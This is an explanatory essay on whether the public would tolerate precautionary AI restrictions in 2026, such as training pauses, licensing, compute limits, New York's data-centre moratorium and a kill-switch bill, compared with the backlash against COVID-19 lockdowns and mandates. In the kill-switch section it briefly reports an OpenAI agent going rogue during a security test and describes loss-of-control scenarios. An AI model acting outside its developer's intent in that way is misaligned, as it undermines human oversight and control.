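# Backlash against COVID-19 restrictions and public tolerance for precautionary AI policy

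## What was restricted in the pandemic and what is proposed for AI

Between 2020 and 2022, governments in most countries tried to slow the spread of COVID-19 by telling people to stay at home, closing schools and businesses, and later requiring masks or vaccination. Support was broad at first, but resentment grew and, in the United States, came to follow party lines. In 2026, American politicians are debating restrictions on artificial intelligence, some of which are meant to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen. Forecasts of how the public would react to such restrictions often draw on the experience of COVID-19, and they differ sharply.

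Pandemic rules and AI restrictions are both precautionary measures, meaning restrictions imposed before a harm is certain, in order to make it less likely or less severe. On American AI policy, American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes policymakers as shifting between the "precautionary principle" and "permissionless innovation", under which developers build and release without asking permission first. Precaution is hard to defend even when it works, because people can see the shop that closed or the product that came late but not the harm that was prevented.

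### The pandemic measures, 2020 to 2022

A lockdown is an order that closes businesses, schools or public places, or tells people to stay at home. A mandate is a legal requirement on individuals or employers, such as a mask or vaccination rule. In the United States, the states imposed most lockdowns and mandates because public health law is mainly a state responsibility. The federal government published guidelines in March 2020 but never ordered the whole country to stay at home.

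Puerto Rico issued the first territorial stay-at-home order on March 15, 2020, and California issued the first state order four days later. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, 2020) covers the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories up to the end of May. Of these 56 jurisdictions, 42 made staying at home compulsory for at least some residents, eight only advised it, and six did neither. The compulsory orders applied in 73% of American counties. Some county governments also issued their own orders, and CDC's *U.S. State, Territorial, and County Stay-at-Home Orders* records these alongside the state orders.

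These orders typically lasted a month or two. Alaska was the first state to let its order lapse, on April 24. By May 31, 22 of the 42 jurisdictions had made their orders advisory, 11 had ended them, and Wisconsin's supreme court had struck down that state's order. The other eight still had a mandatory order covering at least part of the population.

Other restrictions lasted longer, but unevenly. Governors generally let essential businesses stay open and closed the rest. Most states began reopening the rest in stages in late April or May 2020, but several closed bars or indoor dining again when infections rose that summer and winter. California and New York did not lift most of their remaining limits on businesses until June 2021.

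Nearly every public school in the country closed its buildings in March 2020, on the orders or advice of state officials, and most kept them closed until the school year ended. From that autumn, local districts largely decided when to reopen. Some brought children back in August or September 2020, while others taught online for most of the following year, so schooling could differ greatly between neighbouring districts.

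States, cities, counties, school boards and private businesses set mask rules. The first statewide rules date from April 2020, and Hawaii ended the last statewide indoor rule in March 2022. Some states, including Florida, never had one. The federal government required masks on planes, trains and buses from February 2021 until a federal judge in Florida struck the rule down in April 2022.

Vaccination mandates came last. In September 2021 President Biden announced that businesses with 100 or more employees would have to require workers to be vaccinated or tested weekly. The Supreme Court blocked that rule in January 2022 but allowed a separate mandate for staff at health facilities that take federal money, which remained until 2023. Some states and cities went further than the federal government. New York City, for example, required vaccination for workers at private companies from December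 2021 to November 2022.

### Five AI measures under discussion in 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and most of the proposals would bind those companies rather than the public. Of the 2026 measures described here, only New York's order on data centres is in force, and the rest are bills or drafts.

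**A pause on training.** An AI pause halts the development of AI systems above some level of capability or computing power, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. The clearest example is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. Such a pause would restrict developers but leave all existing models in use.

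Much of what people now call slowing down AI is milder than an actual slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, which described the statement when presenting a bill to monitor self-improving AI, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow development, which is less than asking for a slowdown. The coordinated slowdown that several AI company leaders endorsed in September 2026 may also be milder than it sounds. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman was clear that pacing does not mean stopping.

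**Government approval before release.** Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Developers could still train a model before getting approval.

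Compulsory approval differs from the voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models that President Trump established by executive order. He issued the order a few days before Roll Call published *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) in early June. The difference may have narrowed since then. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing by December.

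**Limits on computing power.** Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. A regulator can count operations or chips much more easily than it can measure how dangerous a model is, so computing power appeals to people who want a limit. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, comes close to such a limit. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, to require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to frontier development. Computing power is an obvious input, though the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote does not single it out. Such a limit would restrict a developer's next model but not its present ones. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

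According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the July 2026 version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, treats anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) as a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish information and report incidents, but the bill does not cap how much computing power they may use if they accept these duties.

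**A moratorium on new data centres.** Data centres are buildings full of servers on which companies train and run AI. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts up to a year, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) reported. Fifty megawatts is roughly what 40,000 American homes use.

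The order restricts companies that want to build or expand data centres, but existing ones can keep operating. MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* notes that the order covers only projects whose state permit applications were not yet complete, does not affect local permits, and exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research.

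New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on data centres. Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure because it would have stopped a project in a town that had lost its mill, and proposals in at least a dozen states have made little progress, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Hochul's stated aims were lower utility bills and the protection of natural resources, so the moratorium is a precaution against the local effects of AI rather than the models themselves. It may not slow AI much, since the largest data centres had mostly gone elsewhere.

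**Withdrawal of a model already in use.** In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic harm. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reported that the power is meant for a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. The sponsors announced the bill days after OpenAI said that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test.

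The legal duty here falls on the developer, as it does with a pause or a licence. But a business that runs on a model would notice within minutes if the government switched it off, while users may never notice that a new model is late.

### Backlash, fatigue and party

Backlash is organised or widespread opposition that a measure provokes and that seeks to reverse the measure or weaken those who imposed it. In Wisconsin, for example, the leaders of the state's legislature challenged the stay-at-home order in court and had it struck down in May 2020. Ordinary disagreement is much more common and has smaller consequences. A parent who says the local school stayed closed too long is disagreeing with the policy, but becomes part of a backlash by joining a campaign to remove the school board.

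Pandemic fatigue is declining willingness to bear restrictions as they continue. It can affect people who still think the restrictions are right. Low compliance refers only to what people do. They may break a rule out of need or carelessness, or because they think the danger has passed.

The mobile phone data that Moreland and colleagues collected show how easily falling compliance could be mistaken for opposition. The researchers measured the share of devices that stayed within 150 metres of their usual night-time location. Movement fell in almost 98% of the counties under compulsory orders once the orders began. After the first state relaxed its order, movement rose even in states that had not relaxed theirs. Compliance was evidently slipping in those states, but the data do not show why. People may have been tired, opposed to the orders, or reassured by the reopening elsewhere, a possibility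 the researchers raise.

Compulsion can also make people less willing to do something, an effect called control aversion. For example, a person who would have worn a mask if asked might refuse once the law requires it. Control aversion is one way a mandate could provoke a backlash that a recommendation to do the same thing would not.

In news about AI, "backlash" often means opposition to AI rather than to restrictions on it. Axios used the word for the public anger at the data centre industry that preceded New York's moratorium and helped to bring it about. A backlash against the moratorium would have to come from people who want the data centres built and who organise to get it lifted. Confusing the two would make almost any angry meeting about AI look like evidence that the public will not tolerate precaution, when it may be evidence of the opposite.

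Partisan polarization is a widening gap between supporters of different parties in what they believe, want or do. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters about what position to take. For example, a president's mockery of masks is a cue, and polarization follows if the president's supporters then stop wearing masks while the other party's voters continue. Polarization can occur without backlash, because the two parties' supporters can grow further apart over a rule without either side organising to overturn it. But a party can make backlash easier to organise, because it already has the money, candidates and lawyers that scattered opponents would have to find for themselves.

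The comparison between COVID-19 and AI therefore raises two questions, which could have different answers. Would burdensome measures to slow or restrict AI provoke a backlash like the one against pandemic restrictions? And do the pandemic's lasting political effects, including what people now think of experts and emergency powers, make such measures easier or harder to adopt and keep?

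## The case that AI precautions will meet the same backlash

People who expect a backlash think the public would accept restrictions on AI while it was frightened and then turn against them, and that memories of pandemic lockdowns would make it turn sooner. Some stress the downsides of restrictions. Others distrust the experts who ask for them, or doubt that American politics could produce good ones. These objections don't depend on each other, and some come from people who want strict rules for AI and fear that a badly timed pause would discredit them.

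### Patience that runs out

The argument from cost has four premises:

1. People accept a heavy burden when they are frightened and see no other option.
2. The fear fades sooner than the burden does, especially if the disaster does not come.
3. People then resent the burden and whoever imposed it, and become less willing to accept another.
4. A serious restriction on AI would be a heavy burden, and the disaster might never come.

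If all four are true, the restriction would lose support, and its failure would make the next one harder to impose.

People who worry about AI have disagreed about this. In the LessWrong post *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026), AI risk researcher Katja Grace called for a pause as soon as possible and listed the reasons she hears for waiting. One is that the public might turn against AI safety work in general if AI did not seem to threaten the world after a pause, especially if the pause had done serious economic damage. Grace doubts this and thinks a first pause would make a second more likely, because doing something once usually makes it easier to do again.

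A commenter replied to her with the example of the pandemic. Before 2020, the commenter wrote, people presumably agreed in the abstract that measures against a pandemic could be necessary. They agreed less once governments imposed some, and more people seem to judge those measures badly in retrospect. Opponents have also had years to organise. If this is right, the public may be less ready to act against a new virus than it was in 2020, even though scientists know more. The commenter called this a personal impression and was much less sure that it applied to an AI pause. Another participant, who thinks an AI pause would barely disturb most people, still agreed about lockdowns. This participant thinks uncertainty frightened people enough to accept the first lockdown, but lockdowns became broadly unpopular after that.

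Some people who want to delay a pause seem to assume that the public will accept only a limited amount of pausing, which Grace calls "pausing credit". Suppose that Americans would tolerate about six months of pauses in total before forcing the government to lift them. If the government used up those months in 2027 on models that turned out to be manageable, it would have none left in 2029 for a model that was not. On this view, the best time to pause is the last safe moment, when AI would also be more useful for safety research. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, made a similar argument in March 2020, when he warned that people would tire of restrictions if the government introduced them too early.

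But a pause may use up a lead over rivals rather than public patience. Another commenter pointed out to Grace that the usual limit on a pause is the lead over rivals who do not stop. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, American developers can stop for about eight months before they lose the lead, however patient the public is. The pandemic may be a guide to public patience, but not to that limit. Even patience probably depends on how a measure turns out as well as on how long it lasts. The commenter who raised the pandemic thought that a first attempt helps later ones only if people agree, during it and afterwards, that it was effective, fair and worth its drawbacks.

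So a pause that went badly could use up goodwill, even if no fixed stock of it exists. One commenter described a "bad" pause as one that comes while the immediate risk is low. If the United States acted alone, China might catch up, and powerful interests could say, probably rightly, that the pause had done little to reduce the danger. The commenter saw about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one less likely. Such worries persisted in November 2026, when Grace wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that people around her were very concerned about over-regulation, and that some saw the public as a wild god it would be risky to wake.

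The argument from cost requires AI restrictions to cause losses for ordinary people. A pause on training would leave existing models in use, so the losses would have to come from something else. Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, writes in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that a ban on new data centres would crash the AI market. A crash could hit pension savings and construction jobs, and voters would notice that much sooner than the absence of a new model. For a backlash to follow, they would still have to blame the restriction, and there would have to be no new AI incident to revive their fear. They would also have to take a year without incidents as proof that the restriction was pointless, when it might have prevented harm.

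### Experts who ask for trust again

In 2020 officials asked people to trust epidemiologists and change how they lived. Restrictions on AI might require even more trust, because people could see crowded hospitals during the pandemic, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Anyone who came out of the pandemic feeling misled has a reason to reject AI restrictions.

Roger Bate sets out this argument most fully. Before COVID-19, he expected society to adapt to AI much as it had to railways and electricity. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, published in January 2026 on the website of the Brownstone Institute, a think tank founded by opponents of lockdowns, he writes that institutions' conduct changed his mind. Bate argues that when officials believe survival is at stake, they gain by looking decisive and lose by admitting mistakes. In his account, they choose the heaviest measures,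 treat dissent as a moral failing and keep their emergency powers for as long as they can. He thinks private companies are easier to correct because lawsuits, competitors and damaged reputations punish at least some of their errors.

Governments and international bodies are the most likely to have the power to restrain AI, but their behaviour in the pandemic gives Bate little confidence that they would use it sparingly or give it back. He does not deny that AI could do real harm, but new evidence of danger would not answer his objection, because he expects governments to overreach most when the danger looks greatest. A commenter under Grace's post reached a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear power, arguing that an agency that exists to prevent accidents gains nothing by letting a technology go ahead, so a temporary pause would become permanent.

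Gary Bauer, a conservative campaigner who sought the Republican presidential nomination in 2000, makes the comparison in more partisan terms. In *AI Panic & COVID* (2026), a September column in The Patriot Post, he asks whether fear of AI is "this election year's COVID". He accepts that the virus was new and serious, but says Democratic governors used it as an excuse to shut down the economy and Democrats used it to change election laws, after which Donald Trump lost. He sees the same pattern in 2026, with the economy growing and the midterm elections approaching. He says people are suddenly objecting to data centres, and a 27-year-old researcher has caused national alarm by writing on social media that AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Bauer suspects that some of those spreading the alarm want to crash the economy before Election Day.

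Bauer's suspicion rests largely on timing, and his history leaves out the Republican governors, including those of Ohio and Georgia, who also issued stay-at-home orders. He does concede that AI has dangers, and would have data centres supply their own electricity and water, for example. He opposes a US slowdown because he believes China is six to nine months behind and would benefit from one.

Bauer's column resembles a party cue, though he is a columnist and not a party leader. It does not predict how voters would react to a particular restriction. If Republican leaders repeated his argument, their supporters could come to see AI precautions as lockdowns under a new name before any restriction had affected them. David Strom made a similar argument the next day in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package* (2026). He suggests that someone planned the panic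 in advance, but admits that he has no direct proof. He also reprints a social media post that comes close to a forecast. Its writer thinks that after COVID-19 it may be hard to persuade people that a worldwide elite should control the most powerful technology.

Other comparisons with the pandemic do not predict a backlash. Michael Lind's *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (UnHerd, 2026) has the subheading "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI, and that governments should regulate its uses in medicine, commerce or defence separately. A reader could accept both claims and still expect the public to welcome a new law.

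Andrew Sharp, a writer and podcaster who describes himself as a relative outsider to technology, objects to deferring to AI experts at all. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), he responds to a political podcaster who takes AI warnings very seriously because they come from the people building the technology. Sharp thinks this is backwards and would treat the frontier AI community as "fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong", with high IQs, limited experience outside San Francisco's technology industry, and social and financial incentives of their own.

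He bases this partly on their record. In 2019 Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and other researchers at OpenAI believed that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. The GPT-2 example is stronger, because Amodei gave his jobs forecast up to five years to come true. Sharp also complains that such warnings assume people will be powerless to respond. He points out that most large banks keep backups cut off from the internet, and that launching a nuclear weapon almost always requires several people. If Sharp is right, the public would have grounds to doubt AI experts even without the pandemic.

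Distrust could keep even people who want AI controlled from supporting a pause. According to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026), most people agree that the industry needs oversight, but few trust the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* makes a broader complaint about experts, citing the pandemic and the 2007–08 financial crisis as examples of their poor record.

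The argument from authority depends on distrust of health officials carrying over to AI researchers, who are different people and often work for the companies they warn about. It also assumes that people would support a restriction only because experts told them to. Someone can want to stop a data centre because of rising electricity bills without believing a researcher's forecast about extinction.

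### A pause as bad politics

Leicht argues that supporters of a pause should oppose one even if they are right about the danger. He wrote in March 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the American left, introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. His argument does not draw on the pandemic and concerns Congress more than the public.

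Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, also shared some of the concerns of the bill's sponsors. Leicht considers such agreement a weakness. Ideas that both Sanders and Hawley support, such as a cap on credit card interest, have had little success, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and moderates distrust what both fringes like. Condemning a pause also gives moderates an easy way to show that they favour growth and technology. Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data centre bill within hours, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First".

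If a pause did pass, Leicht expects it to be a bad one. The coalition behind it would include people worried about jobs, the environment and the concentration of wealth. Nearly all of these causes have more voters and lobbyists than the fear of catastrophe, so safety advocates would lose when the details were negotiated. Congress might, for instance, slow the release of new models but let companies keep developing them internally. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, so they would pass the domestic part and put off the international treaty.

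Leicht thinks the treaty is essential. Without it, money, chips and researchers would move abroad, beyond the reach of democratic governments. AI development could move to a single country that refused to join, and he doubts that the United States has enough influence to stop every defector. A pause that covered only the United States would leave the world less safe than no pause. He therefore rejects the usual defence of a flawed bill, that it is at least a step in the right direction.

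Campaigners sometimes reply that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. Leicht answers that this works only when moderates want a milder form of the same thing, and he finds none who want a milder pause. He expects a failed campaign to do lasting damage because politicians would come to judge even careful safety bills by the standards of a presidential primary. He would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent assessment of AI companies and use its findings to design narrow interventions.

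Moderate politicians and foreign governments could defeat a pause in this way long before the public tired of it, so Leicht could be right even if voters never came to resent one. But he must assume that the idea stays tied to the political fringes, that an American pause would come before a treaty, and that a failed attempt would leave damage rather than useful experience. He also wrote six months before several AI company leaders endorsed a coordinated slowdown, which gave the general idea supporters far from those fringes.

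Even a pause that took effect might not last. *We're not ready*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a pause that a president imposes by executive order and that the next president from the other party would probably overturn. It concludes, with little confidence, that such a pause would be bad if enforcement were also patchy and hardware and algorithms kept improving. New York's moratorium on data centres and Trump's voluntary reviews of new models both rest on executive orders, so a successor could cancel either without legislators' approval.

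The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) argues that a "draconian pause" and the near-absence of federal regulation are both politically unsustainable. Stephen Clare proposed something in between in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (2023), on the Effective Altruism Forum. His model is the opposition to housebuilding in England. Campaigners there ask that new houses be affordable, look attractive to existing residents and spare bird habitat, but seldom demand a ban. If developers cannot meet those conditions, the houses do not get built. In the 1940s the Campaign to Protect Rural England helped shape a planning system in which, as Clare describes it, developers seldom get permission and often face onerous conditions when they do.

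Clare thinks these campaigners are wrong about housing but that people worried about AI should copy their tactics. He would require independent safety audits, public reports on risk and compensation for people whose livelihoods automation disrupts, and he would bar companies from releasing models they could not prove safe. He expects voters to accept this more readily than a halt, and he thinks it is closer to the safe progress that most people worried about AI want.

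His advice assumes that people mind a halt more than they mind conditions with the same effect. If no developer can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, strict conditions would stop new releases as surely as a ban, and opponents like Bauer could tell voters so. But England's planning system has lasted nearly 80 years, which suggests that people will long tolerate rules that block a great deal.

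## The case that AI precautions will be tolerated

People who expect Americans to tolerate AI restrictions seldom defend lockdowns. Most accept that lockdowns left people resentful, but think AI restrictions would give them much less to resent, or that people would resent AI companies instead. Many also want AI development to slow down, so they have a motive to be optimistic about the public.

### Most people would lose very little

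Lockdowns affected almost every household. Parents had to supervise lessons at home, and restaurant owners lost their income. But a pause on frontier AI training would require a few companies to stop one kind of work. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), published by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans).

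A commenter who replied to *AI pause: the case for ASAP* expected a pause to cause "minimal disturbance" to the general population. The commenter thought it would become an abstract political question whose benefits and harms people exaggerate, because almost nobody could see an effect in their own life. If the commenter is right, the argument from cost fails at its last premise, because people are unlikely to lose patience with a restriction they don't feel.

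If training were paused, much of what people lost would be as invisible as the harm prevented. A later model might have helped to find a new medicine, but patients would not know what they had missed.

Some proposals are meant to reduce the burden further. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a pause that one company adopts by itself. The company stops its research on more capable models and moves the staff to products or to alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. It resumes training if its rivals don't follow. The company and its investors would bear most of the cost, and there would be no government order to organise against.

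Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, proposes a compulsory and much broader halt that would still let people keep using AI services. Today's AI chips can both train and run models. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI, would stop production of chips used for training and have manufacturers make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models. Even if these chips were stolen or smuggled, they could not be used to train a new model. Krueger believes this could stop AI development without "tanking the U.S. economy". But chip makers would have to redesign their most valuable products, and businesses could run only models that regulators had approved.

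Investors have already shown some nervousness. Olson reported that global markets dipped on the Monday after AI companies endorsed a possible pause in September 2026. AI was one of the few reliable sources of growth that year. The dip was much smaller than the crash Leicht fears, but no pause had begun yet. Olson also says that if China refused to join a slowdown, the United States might restrict Chinese models, which some American companies use because they are cheap. Many of those companies, which would be losing something they already had, might revolt.

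Enforcement could also affect people outside the companies. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) describes a November discussion in which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. Max Hodak, who founded a brain-implant company, objected that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Surveillance of that kind would burden everyone, and many opponents of pandemic rules already feared it.

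The amount of surveillance a ban would need depends on how many computers people could use to violate it. Training a frontier model takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, and Krueger and 26 co-authors estimate that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. Inspectors could therefore start with large data centres and leave home computers alone. Hodak's objection would be stronger if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on much less hardware.

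Even a light burden could become a heavy one if it never ended. In November 2026, Grace thought the risk of failing to restart AI for an extremely long time was low. She compared people who worry about it to someone on fire who won't let her put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will still want it after a halt. She also thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are tiny compared with those of underregulating it, and that a badly designed rule would often just slow development by accident. She admits she may be missing something about the risk of a permanent halt.

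wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, offers a possible answer. This LessWrong author argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that investors frighten easily. A pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, and progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. Wanting the technology back would not be enough to restart it.

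The disagreement matters less for public tolerance than it might seem. An AI winter could last for decades only if voters put up with it, or at least failed to end it. The same condition would have to hold for a temporary pause to become permanent, which the commenter warns could happen, as it did to much of nuclear power. Opponents can't easily expect the same pause both to last too long and to be lifted soon under public pressure.

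### The public already wants restraint

For years many people in AI safety did not seek public support. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore, who campaigns for a global and indefinite AI pause, recalls that they held back because they thought the public did not understand the issue and politicians would think them crazy and stop listening. Then polls published around the time of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter showed wide support for regulating AI, and Elmore began to campaign.

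That support has lasted. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In 2020 governments asked people to give up things they valued, so resentment could grow on its own as the months passed. A restriction on AI would give many people something they already say they want, so its opponents would have to change those people's minds.

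Grace goes further in *AI pause: the case for ASAP*. She thinks the public "substantially hates AI" but feels powerless, partly because people believe that nobody can stop technological progress. She expects that if they saw institutions stop it once, they would demand more. This may help explain why she says that involving the public, which some people fear, is not very dangerous.

The federal government was already holding back some new models when Grace made her case for an early pause. One commenter thought that stopping these releases might be among Trump's most popular moves, and could easily imagine a pause on development being popular too. Another doubted that the public hates AI, since AI apps have topped the app charts for years. People may want both easier access to knowledge and protection against the end of the world.

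Broad public support for AI precautions may still be weak. Wiblin says that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want companies to develop AI more carefully, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. A politician who quietly lifted a pause might lose few votes, while the companies that benefited would remember the favour. Supporters of restrictions point to stronger evidence from the November 2026 midterms, when voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres. Krueger interprets the results as a demand for a pause on AI itself, but some of those votes were probably about electricity bills.

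Opposition might also slow AI without any new law. Geoffrey Miller, an American psychologist, argued in 2023 that people would come to see AI development as evil and would shun those who take part in it. Job losses could start this, especially among lawyers, journalists and other professionals who know how to organise. Disgust at sexual uses of AI, or a violent attack carried out with it, could have the same effect.

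In Miller's account, the stigma would then spread to everyone AI companies depend on. Researchers would leave for well-paid work that their friends and families did not despise, investors would withdraw, and suppliers would refuse to do business with the companies. Laws would also become easier to pass, as they did for chemical weapons after the First World War and for human cloning in the 1990s. Miller expected the public to help with enforcement by reporting secret AI projects, much as people report human traffickers. This would reduce the need for Hodak's surveillance state, though it might still feel like one. When some American cities asked residents in 2020 to report neighbours who broke the pandemic rules, the policy was unpopular.

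Moral disapproval may be growing among the public, but so far investors have not cut off funding as Miller expected. In September 2026 Olson reported that Anthropic was about to seek $100 billion in a share sale that would value the company at $2 trillion.

Public disapproval did stop one technology in Europe, genetically modified (GM) crops. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The first GM crops reached Europe in 1996, but two unrelated events also alarmed people: the mad cow disease crisis that year and the 1997 announcement that scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep. The protests were often small but drew a lot of press coverage.

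Businesses and governments then followed the public. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in 1998, and other large chains did so within about a year. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five governments refused to accept new approvals, which created a de facto moratorium that lasted several years. Strict rules followed. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

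This history suggests that people do not always turn against a precaution when the disaster does not come. GM foods caused no known health catastrophe, yet European shoppers did not turn against the restrictions. They could still buy ordinary food at ordinary prices, much as people could still use existing models during a pause on training. The United States was stricter than Europe on various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, so Europeans were not simply more cautious by nature.

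But GM crops offered European shoppers few benefits they could notice, while many people use AI every day. Europeans were much less hostile to genetic engineering in medicine, where they could see a personal benefit. The crops also had little military importance, so a government that rejected them did not have to fear falling behind China. And European campaigners had allies in office, including Green parties, and could win in one country at a time. An American state that banned frontier training might only persuade the companies to move elsewhere in the country.

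### Distrust that falls on AI companies

Bate expects people who felt misled during the pandemic to reject AI restrictions, but they could decide that AI companies are the powerful institutions they should distrust. Some already have a grievance against Google, which now builds frontier AI, because its subsidiary YouTube removed videos that contradicted health authorities about COVID-19 during the pandemic. Someone who resented Google's power over what people could say about vaccines might welcome government limits on its power over AI.

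The dispute over whether the virus came from an animal or escaped from a laboratory is unresolved, and it could have a similar effect. People who believe in the laboratory leak may remember the pandemic mainly as a danger that scientists created and then hid. Some critics of AI compare risky virus research to work on superintelligence and accuse insiders in both fields of keeping quiet for fear of the public's reaction. People who think this way would see restrictions on AI researchers as a lesson learned from COVID-19.

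Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, comes close to this position on the populist right. His podcast was called *War Room: Pandemic* in 2020, and he became a fierce critic of health officials and vaccine mandates. The bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A post with the same title, written for the book's first anniversary, names Bannon among those who praised the book (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026). His praise shows that one person can oppose vaccine mandates and fear AI, though it does not prove that anger about the pandemic caused that fear. Some Republican politicians who fought COVID-19 rules now also support limits on AI.

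Others on the right have drawn the opposite lesson. In a Patriot Post column, Bauer calls for "a pause on the AI panic" and appeals to much the same distrust of officials and experts.

Distrust of AI companies can also work against restrictions, because some of the companies are asking for them. Olson quotes the technology investor Gavin Baker as saying, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". Baker accepted that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was sincere in proposing new rules, but noted that they would be good for the company's business. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has called the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

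The suspicion extends to the people who would check the companies' work. Anthropic has pointed to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible outside evaluator, and sceptics object that the two have many financial and personal ties. A distrustful public may therefore see a moratorium that the companies fought as a victory over them, but see a licensing system that the companies helped to design, with inspectors drawn from their own circle, as another arrangement among experts.

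### A broad halt until narrower rules are possible

Some supporters of halting AI development think the comparison with lockdowns helps their case. Early in the pandemic, officials had too few tests to know who was infected, so the safest course was to keep almost everyone apart. Once tests and contact tracing became available, infected people and their contacts could stay at home while others went out. These supporters argue that AI is still at the early stage, because researchers cannot reliably tell which future models would be dangerous or which safety methods would control them. They say governments should therefore halt development broadly and narrow the rules as knowledge improves.

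These supporters concede that a halt might be a greater burden than the lockdowns were, because society would have to wait for whatever advanced AI could provide. But they argue that it might also prevent something much worse than COVID-19, and that people accepted enormous burdens in 2020 to prevent deaths. Unlike the claim that a pause would hardly disturb anyone, this argument depends on people thinking a potentially heavy burden is worthwhile.

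The case also relies on the severity of the threat. One participant in the discussion under *AI pause: the case for ASAP* argued that attitudes to COVID-19 would not carry over to a much deadlier virus, and that the public would respond more quickly if a new disease looked like the Black Death, with videos of people collapsing in the street. A second AI pause would likewise probably concern more dangerous models than the first. But a dangerous model may give no visible warning, and the argument for halting early is that governments should act before there is one.

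The slow reopening of some schools also gives people reason to doubt promises to narrow restrictions later. Supporters of an AI halt would have to show that safety tests were likely to improve during it, and that officials would use them to let safer work resume. Another participant in the same discussion thought a pause would have no chance without a framework specifying which conditions would trigger which actions.

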